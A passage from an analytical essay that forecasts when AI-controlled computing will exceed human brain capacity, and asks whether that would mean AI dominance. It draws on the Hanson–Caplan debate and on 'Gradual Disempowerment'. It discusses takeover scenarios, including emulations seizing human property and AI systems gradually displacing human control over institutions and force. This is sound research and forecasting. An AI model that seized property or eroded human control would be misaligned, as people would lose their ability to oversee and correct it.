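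| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Shiller's main conclusion is that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The estimate for the early 2030s fits the mean for 2030 or the median for 2035, but the median for 2030 is under five million. A few unlikely cases in which companies employ vast numbers of AI researchers or office workers make the means much higher than the medians. The high column overstates the uncertainty because it adds up the top 2.5% outcome for every product at once.

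A count of minds is also a poor measure of computing power, since most of these minds would be switched off most of the time. Shiller expects an AI friend to run for about six hours a week, because people spend limited time with friends. If all 1.3 billion minds in the 2050 median ran for six hours a week, fewer than 50 million would be running at any moment.

#### Supply

For the second estimate, Shiller uses Nvidia's sales to calculate that the industry made about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s of AI chips in 2025, which matches the 13 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data for that year. He then describes five scenarios in which chip spending and computing power per dollar rise by different amounts before levelling off. He assumes that chips start to wear out after five years, so even if production stayed at its 2025 level, total computing power would climb to about seven times one year's output.

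His capacity figures imply a crossover date for each scenario, although he was not looking for one. The last column gives these dates for the raw count at B = 10^15.

| Scenario | Yearly chip spending, compared with 2025 | Computing power per dollar, compared with 2025 | FLOP/s in 2030 | FLOP/s in 2050 | Raw crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | 1 times | 1 times | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | Never |
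| Rather conservative | 3 times | 4 times | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | Not by 2050 |
| Moderate | 10 times | 16 times | 6.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^25 | About 2035 |
| Rather optimistic | 25 times | 64 times | 7.1 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^26 | About 2034 |
| Highly optimistic | 50 times | 512 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 | About 2033 |

Three of the five scenarios reach the raw crossover within about two years of each other. With the weights used earlier, AI needs 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s of installed computing power. Only the highly optimistic scenario reaches that total, shortly after 2040, and the other four level off below it.

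Growth has so far been faster than Shiller allowed for. If the 2.5-fold trend continues, the world will have 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s at the end of 2030, more than in his most optimistic scenario, but the disclosed power plans imply a total just below that of his rather conservative scenario. Evidence available in late 2026 therefore doesn't rule out much of his range.

To turn computing power into minds, Shiller has to guess what share of it will run them and how much each one needs. For the share he considers anything from 0.001% to 10%, and thinks the range from 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible. For the size of a mind he uses several benchmarks. One is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. Another is 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough for Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, to process 100 tokens a second. (He also gives 8 × 10^14 for the much larger Llama-3 405B, but by his own rule of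 two operations per parameter that should be 8 × 10^13.)

In the moderate scenario, with 0.01% to 0.1% of computing power running machine minds, the brain benchmark gives 62,000 to 620,000 minds in 2030 and 3 to 33 million in 2050. The Llama-2 benchmark gives about 700 times as many, or 44 to 440 million in 2030 and 2 to 23 billion in 2050. Under the brain benchmark, machine minds outnumber people by 2050 only in the two optimistic scenarios, and only if they use at least 1% of all computing power in the highest scenario or 10% in the other.

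#### Why he doesn't expect computing power to be the limit

Shiller concludes that demand will limit the number of AI minds before the supply of chips does. A person has use for only so many AI friends, and an AI tutor is idle while its pupil sleeps. Chipmakers have kept up with demand for half a century. If demand for minds did exceed supply, higher prices would encourage companies to make more chips and leave fewer idle. Even hundreds of billions of minds by 2050 could run on 0.1% of the moderate scenario's computing power, provided they were small and mostly inactive.

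He makes a similar argument about electricity. One per cent of the world's supply would cost less than $100 billion a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which is affordable for an industry that spent about that much on advanced chips in 2025. Without efficiency gains, this supply would support about 10^23 FLOP/s. He doesn't expect electricity to be a serious constraint below 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP/s.

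Shiller's argument is a good one for his own question, but it doesn't apply to the crossover. At B = 10^15, machines need 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s to match human brains. He thinks power is no obstacle below a certain level, but this is at least eight times that level. And if demand for AI companions is as easily satisfied as he suggests, companies have little reason to build that much. Enough demand would have to come from work with no natural limit, such as scientific research. Shiller recognises that possibility, and it accounts for much of the gap between his medians and his means.

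### Which inputs move the date

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the weighted crossover of 2037. The ranges come from earlier sections, except the one for the control share, which is only illustrative.

| Input | Range | Change in the date from one end to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency weight | 0.001 to 40 | 11.6 years |
| Brain estimate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 10 years |
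| Yearly growth | 2-fold to 3-fold | 5.6 years |
| Control share | 0.01 to 1 | 5 years |
| Which humans, and how much of each | 0.8 to 8.3 billion brain-equivalents | 2.6 years |
| Utilisation | 0.1 to 0.6 | 2 years |
| Installed computing power at the end of 2025 | 8 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 1.4 years |
| General-intelligence share | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 years |

The inputs that researchers can measure best have little effect on the crossover date. Better data on chip sales or installation times would change it by months, and growth in the world's population to 10 billion would delay it by about ten weeks. The general-intelligence share could well increase, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. But even if every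 AI chip ran general-purpose models, the crossover would come only nine months sooner.

The efficiency weight has the widest range, but much of that range comes from comparing brain emulations with language models. A forecaster who expects language models to dominate can ignore the bottom of the range. The brain estimate is then the largest source of uncertainty among the inputs researchers have tried to measure.

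The growth rate and the control share could change the crossover date more than the table suggests. The table keeps growth constant, but flat chip spending after 2030 would by itself delay the weighted crossover by 12 years. The control share could be arbitrarily close to zero, so it could delay the date by much more than five years. On the wider count, AI must control more than half of all machine work to pass people, so with a share of 0.1 it never does, however many chips companies build.

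## Whether more computing power means dominance

The date on which R passes 1 matters only if having more computing power means having more influence over what happens. The argument that it does starts from human dominance over other animals. Many animals are stronger and faster than people, but people think better, so thinking seems to be what confers power. Thinking takes computing, so whoever has more computing power can think more. Computing power is also the practical thing to measure, because a forecaster can count chips but nobody knows how to count influence.

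Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, though people may keep doing some of the others. Output becomes a linear function of computing power and human labour. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

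If Restrepo is right, computing power turns into economic output. But the income goes to whoever owns the computers, and for now people own them. Showing that AI does most of the thinking therefore isn't enough to show that it holds most of the power.

### Ants and engines

The criterion adds up operations as if it made no difference how they were divided. Ants are a good test of that. By popular estimates, there are about 2 × 10^16 ants, with some 250,000 neurons each:

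(2 × 10^16) × 250,000 = 5 × 10^21 neurons

The world's 8.3 billion people have about 86 billion neurons each, or 7.1 × 10^20 in total. Ants collectively have seven times as many neurons as people, but they don't dominate.

Both ant figures are rough, and species differ greatly in size. Ants have more neurons in total than people as long as the average ant has more than about 36,000. Their lead in operations is less certain, because the brain estimate depends mainly on synapses. If a human neuron has 1,000 synapses and an ant neuron has fewer than about 140, people perform more operations. This hardly matters for the comparison, because even if ants had only half as much computing power as people, nobody would say they had half as much influence.

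Ants probably don't dominate humans because they can't combine their neurons into anything like a human mind. A colony can coordinate to build a nest and find food, but a million ants together can't plan a harvest or read a map. People have separate brains too, but language lets them pool what they know. Total computing power is informative only if the separate parts are capable on their own or can work together on hard problems. A billion copies of a feeble AI model might be no better at running a country than one copy.

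Machines must have overtaken human muscle power decades ago, yet they are still tools. This casts doubt on a different part of the argument, the idea that whoever supplies most of a valuable input gains power by it. A healthy adult can sustain about 100 watts of mechanical work. Even if all 8.3 billion people worked day and night at that rate, they would produce only 0.83 terawatts. The world's electricity supply averages about 3.4 terawatts, so motors running on a quarter of it would match that output, without counting cars, ships or aircraft.

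Thinking may be a special case, however. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. A calculator was useless without somebody who knew what to calculate, but AI can increasingly decide which calculations are worth doing as well as do them. An engine could never take over its driver's decisions, so people's long history of controlling engines is weak evidence that they will control AI.

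### How much the other conditions explain

A defender of the criterion can reply that the formula already excludes both cases. An engine has no general intelligence and decides nothing, so its g and c are both zero. Ants control their own neurons, but they aren't generally intelligent, so g alone excludes them.

That is correct, but it leaves open how much computing power itself contributes once both conditions hold. British rule in India is a useful test because both sides were generally intelligent and controlled their own brains. In 1900, British India had about 300 million people and the United Kingdom about 40 million. One human brain has much the same computing power as another, so India had more than seven times as much as Britain, about the same lead that ants have over people in total neurons. Britain still ruled India for several generations, thanks to ships, guns, money and the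 many Indians who worked for it. India's larger population did eventually matter, since a mass movement helped to end British rule in 1947.

AI might turn computing power into influence more easily than a colonised population could. Copies of one system could share the same goals and exchange information very quickly. But coordination would then explain much of their dominance, and R has no term for coordination.

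Forecasters use computing power to avoid measuring influence, but the control share, c, is itself a kind of influence, and nobody has measured it for the world. The criterion therefore replaces one unmeasured quantity with a smaller one. This is some progress, because companies keep records of what their machines do and who approved it, while nobody keeps such records for a whole society.

Computing power also limits how much work a self-directed general system can do. A system with 100 brain-equivalents couldn't do the work of a national civil service, but one with 100 million might. The amount matters, but the argument for dominance depends mostly on generality and control, so an accurate count of chips is of little help to a forecaster who is wrong about those two.

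### Whether owners would still be in charge

In 2016, Hanson and Caplan disagreed about whether more computing power means dominance, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Ems vastly outnumber people in the book, so its world is far past the crossover on any count that credits ems with their own thinking. Hanson wrote of "robots dominating the world", with ordinary humans sidelined and unable to earn wages.

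Caplan objected in a review on Econlib that in the same book, people retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy. He wrote that robots would no more "dominate" them than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of all financial assets and housing, he argued, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ran a company or sat on a board.

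Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, mainly by explaining his choice of words. People at his talks had complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could for a while own most of the em world and decide how to spend its spare resources. He had used their language to acknowledge their concern. Caplan answered, again on Econlib, that the concern was silly, and asked whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars.

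A better answer to Caplan is Hanson's remark in the comments under the original review, where he asked a reader to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today. Most shareholders can sell their shares or vote at an annual meeting, but they don't choose what the firm makes or whom it hires, and they depend on managers to tell them how the business is doing. People who owned an economy that ran too fast for them to follow might be in the same position with everything they owned.

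Caplan himself gave a reason to doubt that ownership would last. Hanson had hoped that ems would leave people alone for the same reasons that workers today don't kill retirees and take their property. Doing so would threaten laws and markets that everyone relies on, and workers have social ties to retirees. Caplan pointed out that ems live through millennia in one human year. Suppose each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations pass in a year:

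1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

That is close to the 40% he gave. After two years the chance would be over 60%. Hanson replied that a "reasonable hope" is not a promise, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers. Caplan's 0.5% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that every generation faces the same risk, regardless of what earlier ones did. But Caplan makes a good point that if machines think much faster than people, an arrangement that looks stable in machine time could be short-lived in human time.

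In a later summary on Econlib, Caplan wrote that people would stay in charge of politics and business if AI systems were psychologically robot-like, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to them. He expected people to copy only docile minds. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagreed because the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots and he expected competition to favour the most productive minds. A docile em and a rebellious one could run on identical hardware, so counting operations can't help settle the dispute.

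### Above the threshold with people in charge

Caplan's shareholders illustrate how a forecaster using R could declare dominance too soon. Suppose machines have ten times the computing power of all human brains, and AI agents choose nearly all of their own tasks. R is then close to 10. But people still own the data centres and staff the police and armed forces, elected legislatures write the laws, and any operator can switch off an agent that misbehaves. Most people would not call that AI dominance, although the formula counts it as dominance if control means choosing tasks.

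Human control of force is probably the most important of these protections. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a dictatorship needs people in its security forces, who can refuse orders or help to overthrow the government, so a ruler can't antagonise them too much. An AI system that tried to govern through human soldiers would face the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate these jobs, partly because machines don't form rival power bases as officials do. A forecaster could learn more about dominance by tracking how far that automation has gone than by observing another doubling of chip production.

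Property is a weaker protection when the economy is growing fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This happened without anyone confiscating their land, because other kinds of wealth grew faster.

The same thing could happen to people within months in Hanson's em economy, which doubles in size every month. If people spent some of their returns, so that their holdings grew 1.9-fold a month instead of doubling, their share of all wealth would fall by almost half in a year. Hanson expects the share of income that humans control to fall slowly. Caplan puts their share of wealth at 100% throughout, because he expects ems to be slaves who own nothing.

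### Below the threshold with people no longer in charge

R could also stay below 1 long after people had lost control. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic about working hours. The criterion compares machines with whole brains at all hours, but people spend only some of their time at work. About 3.5 billion workers at 40 hours a week supply:

(3.5 × 10^9) × 40 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.83 billion brain-equivalents, averaged over the week

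If one brain-equivalent of AI does one person's work, machines could replace every worker on Earth when R is only 0.1. Under Restrepo's linear relationship, wages would fall to half of all income by the time machines did as much work as people, and to about 9% by the time R reached 1.

Work matters here because it helps explain why institutions serve people, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute to two causes. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is steering. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits how much damage they can do.

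If AI does the work, companies and states no longer need people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. They expect competition to push companies and states to rely less on people. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. This can happen without any AI system wanting power or planning to take it.

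People might be slow to notice because their lives could keep improving. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of economic activity. Politicians still vote on laws, but AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, write the text and explain what existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get even necessities, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

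People might lose political influence in this way even if AI systems ran on very little hardware. If systems totalling a million brain-equivalents drafted the world's legislation, allocated its bank loans and chose its military targets, and officials approved whatever they proposed, R would be 0.00012. AI chips were already doing several times that much useful work at the end of 2025. Replacing all human labour would take much more hardware, because the decisions that matter most to people make up a tiny part of the world's thinking.

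One objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička says that every feedback loop in their account makes things worse, while in real societies new technology also provokes strikes, political movements and new laws. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. A widely believed date for machines overtaking human brains in computing power might have that effect.

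Jedlička is right that the slide isn't automatic, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it is. They propose limits on what AI may own and decide, taxes on the revenue it generates, and faster democratic procedures. They worry that each fix increases reliance on another institution. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it just as it stops needing them. Jedlička's historical cases, which he offers as illustrations, show that societies often resist new technology but not how often resistance succeeds. In most of these cases, the people resisting could still withhold work that somebody needed.

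### Other events a forecaster could date

People could also watch for thresholds in measures other than computing power. The table compares R with five alternatives. "Early" and "late" are relative to when people lose control of the decisions that matter.

| Event | What it measures | Who could settle it | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine matches graduate students in an exam | Ability in physics, mathematics and computer science | Examiners | Early |
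| The first human-level AI is a brain emulation | Which technology succeeds first | Whoever judges that a system is human-level | Early, if it happens |
| US output per person grows 15% in a year | Economic growth | A statistical agency | Could be either |
| Labour-force participation falls below 10% | Whether people have or seek jobs | A statistical agency | Probably late |
| AI receives most income or owns most assets | Economic claims | Nobody at present | Late, since the law has to change first |
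| R exceeds 1 | Computing power that AI controls | A forecaster with an estimate of c | Could be either |

The exam comes from Metaculus, where Anthony (2016) asked in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* whether a machine would match people in a test set by expert interviewers. According to Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, three interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet.

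In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that a machine would manage this before 2040. The estimate on Anthony's question had been 97.5% in October 2024, with half as many people forecasting. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders in May 2026 gave a 74% chance that a machine would pass the same test before 2030. Holding such an exam and agreeing on the result would be fairly easy. But a machine could pass while people still made every decision about how to use it, so passing is at most an early sign of dominance.

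Forecasters are even more confident that emulations won't come first. On the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 429 forecasters put the chance at 1.5% in December 2024. If they are right, Hanson is less likely to win his even-odds bet with Fox, although he could still win if emulations arrived later and held more of AI's computing power at the crossover. The question doesn't address dominance, because either kind of AI could be obedient or not.

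Hanson has a similar bet with the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before AGI built from scratch. Its trigger is labour-force participation falling below 10%, which is much simpler than one based on gate operations. Barnett put the question to Metaculus forecasters in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and 71 of them gave Hanson a 3% chance in October 2024. Statistical agencies already publish participation rates, and the US figure is a little over 60%, so a fall to 10% would clearly be a drastic change. What it would mean is less clear, because Caplan's comfortable shareholders would have no jobs either, and he considers them to be in charge.

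Smaller falls in labour force participation would show up sooner. One condition of deBoer's wager on a normal economy is that at least 68% of Americans aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force on the test date. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gives that date as 14 February 2029, and in April 2026 its traders put the chance of meeting the condition at 87%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected participation to stay near its historical trend, but they gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could cause a large fall.

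In August 2026, two groups bet on economic growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll wrote up the bet. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. If the winners simply take the losers' money, the side betting on fast growth breaks even at a 20% chance. Growth that fast would be strong evidence that machines were doing a great deal of new work, but it could also make people richer and leave them fully in control.

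Shares of income and assets come closer to what Hanson and Caplan were arguing about, but the available figures don't measure AI's share. In the same April 2026 market, Manifold traders gave an 87% chance that the richest 0.1% of Americans would hold less than 30% of the country's wealth when deBoer's wager comes due. That forecast concerns inequality among people. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so they count anything AI earns as income for its owners, and would do so even if those owners had stopped making any of the decisions.

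Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of output to be counted separately from those of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would be far harder to collect than chip sales, and companies might not want to disclose them. But unlike R, they would cover the case in which AI makes the important decisions using little computing power.
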